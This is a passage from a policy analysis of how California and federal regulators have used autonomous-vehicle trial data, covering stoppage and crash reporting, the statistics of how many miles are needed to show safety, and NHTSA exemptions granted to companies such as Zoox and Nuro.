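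Cruise said monthly reports would require it to hire people and take others away from improving the service. The companies also doubted that the commission's staff could analyse data that often. This was a good objection, since reports that nobody reads create work without helping the regulator. The commission settled on quarterly reports but noted that staff could ask for urgent data at any time.

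Waymo and the trade association also warned that the public might misread figures on routine stops. The history of the disengagement reports gives some support to this argument. The commission called the argument premature and said it could decide later how much to publish and in what form.

The decision does not estimate how many hours or dollars the reporting would take, so both sides' arguments about burden are hard to assess. The companies probably had most of the raw information already, since they must know when a car has called for help and when it moved again. Sorting that information into the commission's categories was harder. The commission accepted that this was difficult for the first quarter of 2025, when it let deployment companies report every stop of two minutes or more without working out which ones had needed assistance. Waymo and Zoox had asked for at least 180 days to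 prepare but got less than two months before they had to start collecting data.

### The promised review

In its 2020 decision, the commission promised a later rulemaking to evaluate the companies' data and revise its rules. McCray and colleagues had rarely found this kind of planned review in American regulation. The commission was due to start the next phase of the deployment program by February 2025, but it did not open the new rulemaking, R.25-08-013, until 28 August 2025.

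The first major result was a proposed decision of 4 September 2026, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Much of it concerns exemptions from the commission's general rules for charter carriers, which were written for conventional cars with human drivers. Companies had repeatedly asked for the same few exemptions, such as permission to use cars that belonged to a parent company. Zoox needed an exemption from a 19-point inspection because its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, also lacks the windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and speedometer that the inspection covers.

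In the pilot, staff could grant an exemption for up to 12 months and renew it once, although pilots often last longer than two years. In the deployment program, the commissioners had to issue an order for each exemption, even when nobody opposed it. The draft would let staff approve the familiar exemptions in both programs. An exemption would last as long as the company kept its authorization and the facts supporting the exemption stayed the same. Zoox would no longer need permission to skip inspections of equipment that its vehicle lacks and no other law requires.

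Other parts of the draft matter more for safety:

- **Suspended permits.** Once the DMV had reinstated a company, CPUC staff could do so too, if the company showed that it had fixed the cause. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to have this power only for pilots with a safety driver, and never where the suspension concerned safety or misleading the commission.
- **Operating areas.** More companies would have to publish where, when and in what weather their cars may run. Cities wanted this, while Tesla argued that such information contained trade secrets.
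- **New kinds of road.** A company already in service would not have to attest to another 30 days of road experience when its operational design domain changed. Los Angeles's transport department had wanted this for changes such as adding freeways.
- **Airports.** Driverless pilot cars could serve airports for the first time, with the airport's written consent, an updated safety plan and a notice of approval from staff.

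*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Thirty more days of driving might not have revealed the problem, but the timing of the ban does not support the argument that experience on one type of road carries over to another. Local transport officials responded by again calling for more local control.

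The commissioners unanimously approved new airport rules on 3 December 2026, according to 驾驶美学 (2026), in *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, an article that the Chinese portal Sina labels as AI-generated. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, also reports a 5–0 vote and adds that the commission dropped its own approval step. Operators still need the right permit, the airport's consent and an email to the commission, according to a second AI-generated article on Sina, 洗车日 (2026), *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*. If these accounts are right, the final rule is looser than the September draft. The commissioners most likely voted on a revised version of that draft, but neither Sina article mentions exemptions, so it remains unconfirmed whether the part on exemptions passed as written.

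### How far the information got

If the commissioners adopted the exemption rules, the rules pass the four-step test. Companies filed written requests, staff reviewed them over several years, and the CPUC cited the results in its draft: nobody had contested an exemption or observed a safety problem from one. The learning is procedural, and the rules give Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen the longer exemptions they had asked for. That is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because who legally owns a car has little to do with how safely it drives, and longer exemptions save the public some staff time.

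The 2024 reporting decision also passes the test, though only partly because of the trial's own data. The commission cited the growth in driverless mileage, which it knew from the quarterly reports, as a reason to ask for more data. But it couldn't have learned from mileage that it needed to ask about stalled cars. It learned that from San Francisco's complaints about cars stalled on the city's streets, and without them it would probably have gone on collecting waiting times.

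The stoppage reports have clearly passed only the first step. Four quarters of reports were due by 17 February 2026, when the commission stopped taking comments for the draft, and two more were due by the time the draft came out. Staff may have analysed them, but the draft cites none of their figures. The commission also let the service grow without waiting for its review. In August 2026, its staff approved a Waymo expansion (CPUC, 2026) that, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*, covered Sacramento, San Diego and more of Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

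Much of the draft dealt with matters such as license plates, which the commission could decide without stoppage data. The data was relevant to airports, because one stalled car at a terminal can hold up everyone behind it. Waymo was already serving airports, and its reports give the coordinates of every stoppage of two minutes or more. Staff could have checked how often Waymo's cars had got stuck there, and for how long, before the commission opened airports to companies with less experience. The rulemaking is still open, so the commission can do this for its later decisions.

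## Federal crash reports and how much driving a rule needs

Until June 2021, the federal government mostly relied on companies to volunteer information about their self-driving vehicles. Since then, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes and has reviewed thousands of reports. But it has never required them to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate the vehicles' crash rate from the reports alone.

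### The voluntary years

In September 2017 NHTSA published guidance that listed 12 safety topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and the operational design domain. The agency invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering them. Each company chose its own evidence, and NHTSA did not approve the assessments or require crash counts or mileage. Waymo published the first in October 2017. Two years later only 16 companies had published one, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board, which investigates crashes for the federal government, criticized the voluntary approach.

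In June 2020 NHTSA added AV TEST, a website with a map showing where companies were testing and what kinds of vehicle they were using. It started with nine companies and eight states. At the peak, 58 companies had permits to test with a driver in California alone, according to the California State Assembly, so most of the industry was missing at first. Neither scheme could have supported a rule about safe driving, because a company with a bad record could leave that record out.

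NHTSA heard about crashes haphazardly. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency learned of them from the media, from police and other local bodies, or from companies that chose to contact it.

### The Standing General Order

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA used its power to demand information from named companies, so it did not need to write a regulation. But the order is temporary. The current version runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA is preparing a permanent rule to replace it.

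NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers both ADS and Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched off just before impact. A vehicle can also be "involved" without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed to another collision. Companies must report alleged crashes before verifying them, even if they heard of them only from a news story or a customer. Each violation can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

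In 2021 companies had 24 hours to report the serious crashes. A 2023 amendment gave them five days for less serious ones, as Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, explain. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, abolished the one-day deadline altogether. The deadlines are now:

| Most serious result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
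|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

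The third amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and updates with nothing new. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has different information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that these and other changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

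Even the lower figure may be too high for now, because it is based on about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. Companies reported 517 between mid-June and the end of December 2025, a pace of roughly 950 a year. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, that is about 1,900 hours a year for the whole industry, not counting updates to earlier reports. The burden could still grow quickly if the fleets do.

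The cuts make sense for an agency looking for defects, since minor bumps had seldom led it to investigate. But the crashes in the last row of the table include some that the automated vehicle may have caused. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind taps its bumper, doing $800 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report the crash. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary. It relies on more severe crashes, complaints and news reports to spot patterns in such crashes.

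The new threshold also makes trends harder to follow. If the number of reports fell after June 2025, the cars might have improved, or companies might have stopped filing reports that NHTSA no longer required.

### What NHTSA got from the reports

In the same six and a half months, companies reported 787 alleged Level 2 crashes in addition to the 517 involving an ADS. NHTSA says that by July 2026 its discussions with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency doesn't say how many of these concerned an ADS, so it is impossible to tell how many came from self-driving trials rather than ordinary cars with driver assistance.

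This is a respectable result for what NHTSA calls an "enforcement tool". Finding a defect doesn't require a crash rate. One report of a car driving into a chain across a road could be enough for an investigator to start asking questions, and a recall can then fix every vehicle with the same software. But a recall binds only the company that carries it out, as Pony.ai's recall of three cars did.

The reporting order is the clearest case of regulatory learning here. NHTSA collected reports for four years, noticed which kinds led to follow-up, cited that experience and changed what companies must file. It took all four steps from information to rule, though what it learned was procedural.

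### Why a crash count is not a crash rate

The State Assembly's June 2026 briefing gives totals of 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021. California's total is about three times Arizona's, but the two states would have the same crash rate if companies had driven three times as far in California, and California's rate would be much lower if they had driven ten times as far. The federal reports don't contain the mileage needed to compare the rates, and NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns readers about this.

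After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, NHTSA found that Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system had 40% fewer crashes with airbag deployments than earlier Teslas without it. Kalra (2017), a RAND researcher, pointed out in her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the agency's report gave neither the miles each group had driven nor the statistical significance of the difference. Without that information, readers could not judge from the report whether Autopilot had made the cars safer.

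In 2026 NHTSA considered requiring companies to report mileage under its crash-reporting order and declined, though investigators can still ask a company for it case by case. NHTSA told commenters that the order is an early-warning system not built for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that adding mileage would change its focus and increase the reporting burden. The point about focus is fair, but the one about burden is weak, because a fleet operator surely knows how far its cars have driven and California already requires companies to report monthly test mileage.

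Mileage alone would not be enough, because the crash counts are also flawed. Before June 2025, the maker of a vehicle and the developer of its driving system could each report the same crash. NHTSA gives matching reports a common incident number, but this can fail when a field such as the vehicle identification number is wrong or missing. Some companies also labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2. Companies with better data can also look more dangerous because they learn of more crashes. A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash within moments from the car's own data, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of it.

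Crashes by human drivers are even harder to count. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that states set different dollar thresholds for when police must record a crash that only damages property, and that some places have stopped collecting these records. If a robotaxi scrapes a bollard and does $300 of damage, its company has to tell NHTSA, but a human driver who did the same would probably tell nobody. A comparison that includes minor crashes will therefore tend to make automated cars look worse than they are.

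Comparisons can also mislead when the human rate counts crashes but the robotaxi rate counts crashed vehicles. If two human-driven cars collide after driving 100,000 miles each, that is one crash in 200,000 miles. If one of them is a robotaxi, its company has one crash in 100,000 miles, because it counts only its own fleet's mileage. A fair comparison would count crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis, which can almost double the human rate.

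### How much a clean record proves

A vehicle that has driven m miles without a crash may have been lucky, so its true crash rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians can calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

Call the true rate r crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given the vehicle less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. That means solving:

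e^(−rm) = 0.05

rm = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/m

After m miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/m. The same formula works for deaths, injuries or any other event, as long as none has happened.

In 2015 American drivers had 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, according to Kalra. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 268 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000112) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. RAND's better-known figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock published in 2016, comes from the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate of 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover those 275 million miles.

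That is the best case, because a single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the miles needed to about 420 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.6 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra concluded that death rates could not be used to prove test fleets safe before release, but that the question would be easy to answer once the cars were in wide use.

Testing a fleet's injury rate takes far less driving because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet could show that it matched the 2015 average by driving about 3.8 million miles without injuring anyone. The early trials did not reach even that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Average drivers would have had about one injury over the same distance. With so few injuries to compare, Google's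 cars could have been several times safer than people or several times more dangerous. In a study Kalra cites, Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech found signs of fewer property-damage crashes but could not reach a conclusion on injuries or deaths.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent, and neither fits robotaxis well. The rate changes as companies update the software and move onto different roads, and failures aren't independent when hundreds of cars run the same program. Millions of miles of ordinary driving would have done little to predict what happened during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly.

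One way around the mileage problem is to test the software while a human drives. Tesla announced in 2016 that its system would run in a "shadow" mode, making decisions without carrying them out, so that engineers could compare them with the driver's. Kalra thought this could produce evidence in weeks that would take a small test fleet decades to gather. But nobody had yet validated the method, and a company with no ordinary cars on the road can't easily use it.

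### California's minimum test mileage

The California DMV's April 2026 rules require companies to drive a minimum distance before they can move to the next permit. A company tests first with a safety driver, then without a driver, and then applies for deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states, on comparable roads.

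The table shows what driving these distances without any injuries would prove. It uses Kalra's national average of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.78 per million, for comparison.

| Miles without an injury | Highest plausible injuries per million miles | Multiple of the US average | Chance that a vehicle ten times as dangerous as average would have a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low-speed vehicles) | 300 | 385 | 92% |
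| 50,000 (light vehicles) | 60 | 77 | 68% |
| 500,000 (heavy vehicles) | 6 | 8 | 2% |
| 3.8 million | 0.78 | 1 | Almost zero |

A car that injured someone every 17,000 miles on average could, with luck, drive 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. A car ten times as dangerous as the average driver would do so about two times in three. The truck minimum is much more demanding, although a truck several times as dangerous as the average vehicle could still pass. These comparisons are rough, since the national average covers every kind of road and counts injured people per mile, with the double-counting problem described above, but no reasonable correction would close the 77-fold gap between the first car and the national average.

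The rules are less strict than those assumed in the table. They don't require a crash-free record, so a company that has had crashes can still apply, although it must submit its reports. The miles that qualify a company for driverless testing are driven with a test driver aboard, whose job is to prevent crashes. A clean record in that phase therefore shows that the software is safe together with a test driver, who will be absent in driverless testing.

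The minimums are based on how far companies had already driven, not on a calculation of this kind. The 50,000 miles reflect earlier applicants' testing records, and the California DMV took the 500,000 from the distances truck companies had driven elsewhere. Neither figure shows whether that much driving was enough. The department says it will not rely on mileage alone and will also judge the company's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough.

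A minimum of 50,000 miles is still useful for finding frequent problems. A car that gets stuck once every 5,000 miles will get stuck about ten times during the test, and engineers can study every case. The DMV could have presented the requirement as a test of basic competence, but its press release listed it under "enhanced safety readiness criteria", which might lead the public to overestimate what 50,000 miles of testing can show.

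California's new reporting rules will do more for safety research than the minimums. The state now collects both mileage and crash reports in the federal format, so it can calculate crash rates. The California DMV has also tied its crash reporting to the June 2025 version of the federal order and will keep that version in force even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

### Studies of the large driverless fleets

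Once Waymo's fleet had driven tens of millions of miles without a driver, researchers could make comparisons that had been impossible in the Google years. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and its mileage from the company, and compares these with human crash records adjusted to match Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types.

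Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types.

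These differences are much too large to be chance, and small errors in the human benchmark would not remove them. However, all the authors worked for Waymo, which supplied the mileage, and they chose the benchmark and the adjustments. The study also covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Average drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even having no deaths would have been unremarkable.

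Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than a human baseline built by the insurer Swiss Re from its own data. Claims are a good check on the other study because they don't depend on whether police filed a report. They measure something slightly different, however, because a liability claim requires someone to blame the insured driver. When another car rear-ends a robotaxi, there is usually no claim against the robotaxi. The research team came from Swiss Re and Waymo, so the check was not fully independent.

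Independent researchers have had a harder time because they lack mileage data. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), at the University of Central Florida, compared about 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automated systems to about 35,000 involving human-driven vehicles. They reported that automated vehicles were generally less likely to crash in similar situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. It is hard to tell from crash records alone whether automated vehicles handle low light badly or did more of their driving at dawn and dusk.

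Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against NHTSA's public files, though companies may ask the agency to withhold the description of what happened and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Mileage is harder to check, and California's regulators are in the best position to do it because companies report their mileage to them directly. The regulators could repeat the Waymo study for the state without relying on the company's choices.

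### What each amount of driving can settle

Tens of thousands of miles of driving are enough to learn about frequent events, such as stalls, calls for remote help and hard braking. Most serious testers in California could drive that far from the early years, so it is frustrating that neither state agency collected regular data on stalls until 2025. A trial of this size can justify a rule on how quickly a company must move a stuck car, but it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

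A regulator can start to compare injury rates after a few million driverless miles, if it has a decent human baseline. It could then identify a fleet that was several times worse than average and halt its expansion. With tens of millions of miles, it can compare rates of serious injury and of particular kinds of crash, as the Waymo studies show. Comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles, and detecting small differences between them takes billions.

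By these standards, the evidence for a rule based on injuries existed by about 2024, at least for Waymo. Regulators could not have learned much from it about Zoox or Tesla, because each company's software is different. A regulator could deal with this by extending Fraade-Blanar and Kalra's staged caps to every company, and letting each fleet grow only after it had driven enough miles at an acceptable injury rate.

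In March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for an ADS. By law, these must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to check that a vehicle complies before they sell it. A crash rate that takes 50 million miles to measure can't serve as that test, but it could help NHTSA choose one by showing which results on a test track or in simulation go with fewer injuries on the road. NHTSA would need to know how far each fleet has driven to make that comparison, but it declined to collect that figure two months after starting work on the requirements.

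## Federal exemptions from vehicle standards

A company that builds a robotaxi without pedals, mirrors or windshield wipers needs an exemption from NHTSA, because the agency reads its standards as requiring that equipment. This gives NHTSA leverage that it lacks over companies whose cars comply, since it can demand data as a condition of the exemption and withdraw the exemption if the vehicles perform badly. NHTSA made little use of this leverage in commercial exemptions before 2026, and the standards it proposed that year have no clear link to anything exempted vehicles did on the road.

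### The two routes

A **general exemption** lets a manufacturer sell vehicles that fail particular standards or use them commercially. Lawyers call it a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that governs it. It lasts two or three years, and self-driving companies normally apply on grounds that limit them to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA lists four grounds in its July 2026 notice, and the applicant has to establish at least one:

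1. Complying would cause the company substantial economic hardship, even though it has tried in good faith to comply.
2. The exemption would make it easier to develop a new safety feature or evaluate it in the field, and the feature is at least as safe as the standard.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

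NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and publish its decision. It must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

A **special exemption** covers research, demonstrations, training and a few other purposes, such as racing and display. NHTSA discusses the request with the applicant, then sends a letter setting out the conditions, usually without public comment. Until April 2025, only imported vehicles could get this exemption, because NHTSA had written the relevant regulations for imports.

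From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA gave special exemptions to more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states. About a quarter of the vehicles received their exemptions in 2025. The average project had little more than one vehicle, which is enough to learn how often a shuttle gets stuck but far too few to learn how often it hurts someone. Pooling the projects' data would have helped more with common problems than with crash rates, because more than 40 applicants were testing different vehicles and software.

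NHTSA's notice gives the number of vehicles, projects, applicants, cities and states. It gives no mileage, crash total or safety finding from ten years of these projects. The agency describes the program's procedures as having "proven effective", but it uses this to justify copying the way the program handles conditions, and offers no evidence that the vehicles were safe.

### Nuro and General Motors

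Nuro, a delivery company, received its general exemption in February 2020 for the R2, a small electric vehicle that carried goods but no people, at up to 25 mph. NHTSA exempted the R2 from requirements for outside mirrors and an ordinary windshield, and from a rule on rear-view cameras that served no purpose without a driver. Nuro could build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. It had to report on how the vehicles and their driving system performed, and keep the communities where they operated informed.

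NHTSA granted the exemption on the third ground, for low-emission vehicles. The second ground, for evaluating safety features in the field, seems to suit a trial of driverless delivery better, but the law lets the agency collect the same data under either ground.

Nuro never built anything close to 5,000 of these vehicles, and its reports had little visible effect on later rules. The rule most likely to have drawn on them is the 2022 crashworthiness rule, which relieved delivery vehicles with no occupants, such as the R2, of standards meant to protect occupants. But NHTSA had proposed that rule in March 2020, a month after granting the exemption, when Nuro can have had almost nothing to report.

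Nuro's R2 was exempted from FMVSS No. 500, which covers low-speed vehicles. A newer application suggests that the standard did not change enough afterward for similar vehicles to comply without an exemption. In July 2026, more than six years after Nuro's exemption, NHTSA was reviewing Robomart's request for an exemption from parts of No. 500 for a low-speed driverless vehicle, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

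General Motors applied for an exemption twice and never got a decision. Its first application, in January 2018, was for a version of its Bolt electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA took public comments in 2019, and General Motors withdrew the application in 2020. In February 2022 it applied again, for the Cruise Origin robotaxi. NHTSA took comments that summer but still hadn't decided in 2024, when General Motors shelved the Origin and withdrew the second application.

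Neither application led to any driving under a general exemption. Cruise meanwhile tested Bolts that kept their steering wheels and needed no exemption. As a result, much of what regulators learned about its driving came through California.

NHTSA has said that applications for automated vehicles needed extensive follow-up, and that it found it impractical to write one fixed set of conditions for software that would keep changing. This is believable, and the delay alone doesn't show that NHTSA was stalling, but the agency received its first such application in 2018 and didn't announce a solution until June 2025.

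### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, first tried to do without an exemption. Its vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no controls for a human driver. On 30 June 2022, Zoox certified that the vehicle met every applicable federal standard, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), which opened an investigation into the certification the following March.

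In 2024 three NHTSA employees took calipers, a ruler, a set of scales and masking tape to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas for an inspection (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When NHTSA closed the case, it recorded that in December it had given Zoox an inspection report listing several apparent violations.

NHTSA and Zoox disagreed about what the standards meant. NHTSA held that a vehicle needs certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even if nobody will ever drive it. Zoox maintained in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it had certified its vehicle in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that such vehicles need no driver's seat and can do without at least some controls. Zoox applied for a special exemption anyway "to resolve this matter", on the understanding that it could keep operating in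 the meantime. NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation.

Zoox was already running its robotaxis on public roads in California and Nevada when it applied for an exemption. Because it had certified them as compliant, it had none of the reporting duties that come with an exemption. A company that interpreted the standards generously therefore had to give NHTSA less information than one that acknowledged its vehicles did not comply and asked for an exemption.

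### What Zoox had to report

The letter from NHTSA (2025) granting the special exemption sets 28 conditions. Zoox could not earn money from fares. It had to keep a trained remote assistant on duty whenever the vehicles ran, and to stay off the road in heavy rain, snow, fog or winds above 25 mph. The reporting duties were extensive:

- **Within one business day:** crashes, other risky contact with people or objects, and any injury.
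- **Within five business days:** traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, vehicles that someone had to recover from a travel lane, and stops in a travel lane of more than two minutes that needed outside help.
- **Every month:** unplanned disengagements, system failures, unplanned help from remote staff, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, connections lost for more than 15 seconds, and acceleration or braking above about 0.5g.
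- **Every month, for each vehicle:** the miles driven.

In principle, this is better evidence than either California agency had collected by then, or than had been collected under the federal crash-reporting order. The monthly reports give each event's location, weather, speed and software version, so NHTSA can check whether hard braking fell because of a software update or because the vehicles moved to quieter roads. Zoox also had to keep video of the events for at least four months.

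One condition required Zoox to send NHTSA, within five business days, a copy of every periodic safety report it gave to a state or city. This helps with the problem of companies reporting to offices that can't write the rule. Another condition required the company to report injuries involving similar vehicles abroad.

NHTSA also limited Zoox to 50 vehicles at a time until the company had filed a full month of reports, supplied some further figures, met with the agency and "reasonably" considered its feedback. This resembles Fraade-Blanar and Kalra's staged caps, but their caps include a safety threshold, and NHTSA published no number that Zoox had to meet. The agency could still suspend the exemption if the figures were alarming.

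The public saw little of this. The released letter has redactions, NHTSA withheld the appendices as confidential business information, and none of the visible conditions requires anyone to publish the monthly reports. Outside researchers therefore can't use those reports to do the kind of study Waymo published about its own cars.

Two recalls suggest what regulators can learn from the reports. On 26 August 2025, three weeks into the exemption, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the oncoming lane. Zoox searched its field data and by 5 December had found 62 cases of vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. The exemption required Zoox to report unexpected lane departures, so its reports may have helped NHTSA follow the problem. But the recall report's account begins with Zoox's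 own monitoring, and the company might have found the problem without any exemption.

The link is much clearer in the second case. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene with no cones around it, braked hard and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox told NHTSA five days later, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes that notification to the company's duties under the exemption program. After talks with the agency, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis on 8 July. The crash-reporting order might not have covered this event, because the robotaxi didn't hit anything.

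An exemption report therefore contributed to a safety fix within three weeks, but only in Zoox's software. Smoke can blind any company's sensors, so the obvious next step would be to include smoke in a test that every company has to pass.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox also applied for a general exemption, which would let it charge for rides. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March 2026 and asked the public what conditions to attach.

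TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, objected that approval would set a "de facto standard" for automated vehicles, and urged NHTSA to write enforceable requirements instead of "governing by exemption". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported exemptions as a source of data for performance-based standards. These positions can be reconciled, because an exemption can produce data for a standard, but only if NHTSA collects the right data and then writes the standard. TTD had reason to doubt that NHTSA would write it.

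Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the lobbying group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the Associated Press that "there really was no data behind the promises" Zoox had made (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*). By then NHTSA should have had most of a year's monthly reports from Zoox, including mileage. If those figures were good, publishing them would have been the simplest way to answer Kurdock.

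NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption on 30 July. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and exempts the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and lights, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public, and it still needs state and local approval to charge fares.

The legal basis was the fourth ground, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's hardware systems exceeded what the waived standards require, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (*Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA had a federal requirement to compare Zoox's brakes with, but none for its driving.

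The cap on exempt vehicles, which worried Fraade-Blanar and Kalra in 2017, now looks less restrictive. Suppose a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, about four times as far as a typical American car. The 105 vehicles that Zoox had in July 2026 would drive about 5 million miles a year, enough to start comparing injury rates with those of human drivers. A full fleet of 2,500 would drive 125 million, enough to compare serious injuries and particular types of crash. It might even be possible to compare deaths in the second year if Zoox used its whole allowance, though it would have to build vehicles very fast.

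### Conditions that can change

The main novelty in the commercial exemption is the operational authorization, a separate document that says where and how Zoox's vehicles may run. NHTSA can replace it when Zoox asks to expand or when a problem appears. The exemption itself has one permanent condition, which subjects Zoox to continuing oversight. In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to a general exemption, and any it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicles.

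Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main terms. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available, disclose major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on events such as disengagements, lane departures and moving violations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger. Claims Journal adds that Zoox must publish maps of where it operates.

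This is clear procedural learning. While processing applications under the old method, NHTSA found that fixed terms caused delay and were poorly suited to software that changes. It cited that experience when it changed its practice. It took the new method from the special exemptions, where it had been adjusting conditions by letter for years. It also published guidance on what applicants should submit, based on the questions it had repeatedly had to ask.

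The new process seems faster. NHTSA decided on Zoox's application less than five months after publishing it for comment, compared with about eleven months for Nuro's. But this compares only two cases, and by 2026 the agency had spent three years examining Zoox's vehicle. The Trump administration had also made faster approvals a goal, so it might well have changed the process regardless of NHTSA's experience.

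Flexible terms could make exemptions better experiments. NHTSA could allow Zoox onto faster roads in one city, keep it on slower roads in another and compare the results. Its July notice includes no plan that systematic, and the main example it gives of what might lead to a change is a company's request. The notice also provides for public comment on the original application but does not mention comment on later authorizations. A small low-speed service could therefore grow into something quite different without the public getting a formal chance to object.

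### AV STEP and why NHTSA dropped it

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed the voluntary *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, which would have made the exchange of permission for data much more explicit. Participating companies could have received exemptions from vehicle standards, in some cases with limited commercial use. In return, they would have reported data to NHTSA, some of it for publication, and had independent assessors examine their safety.

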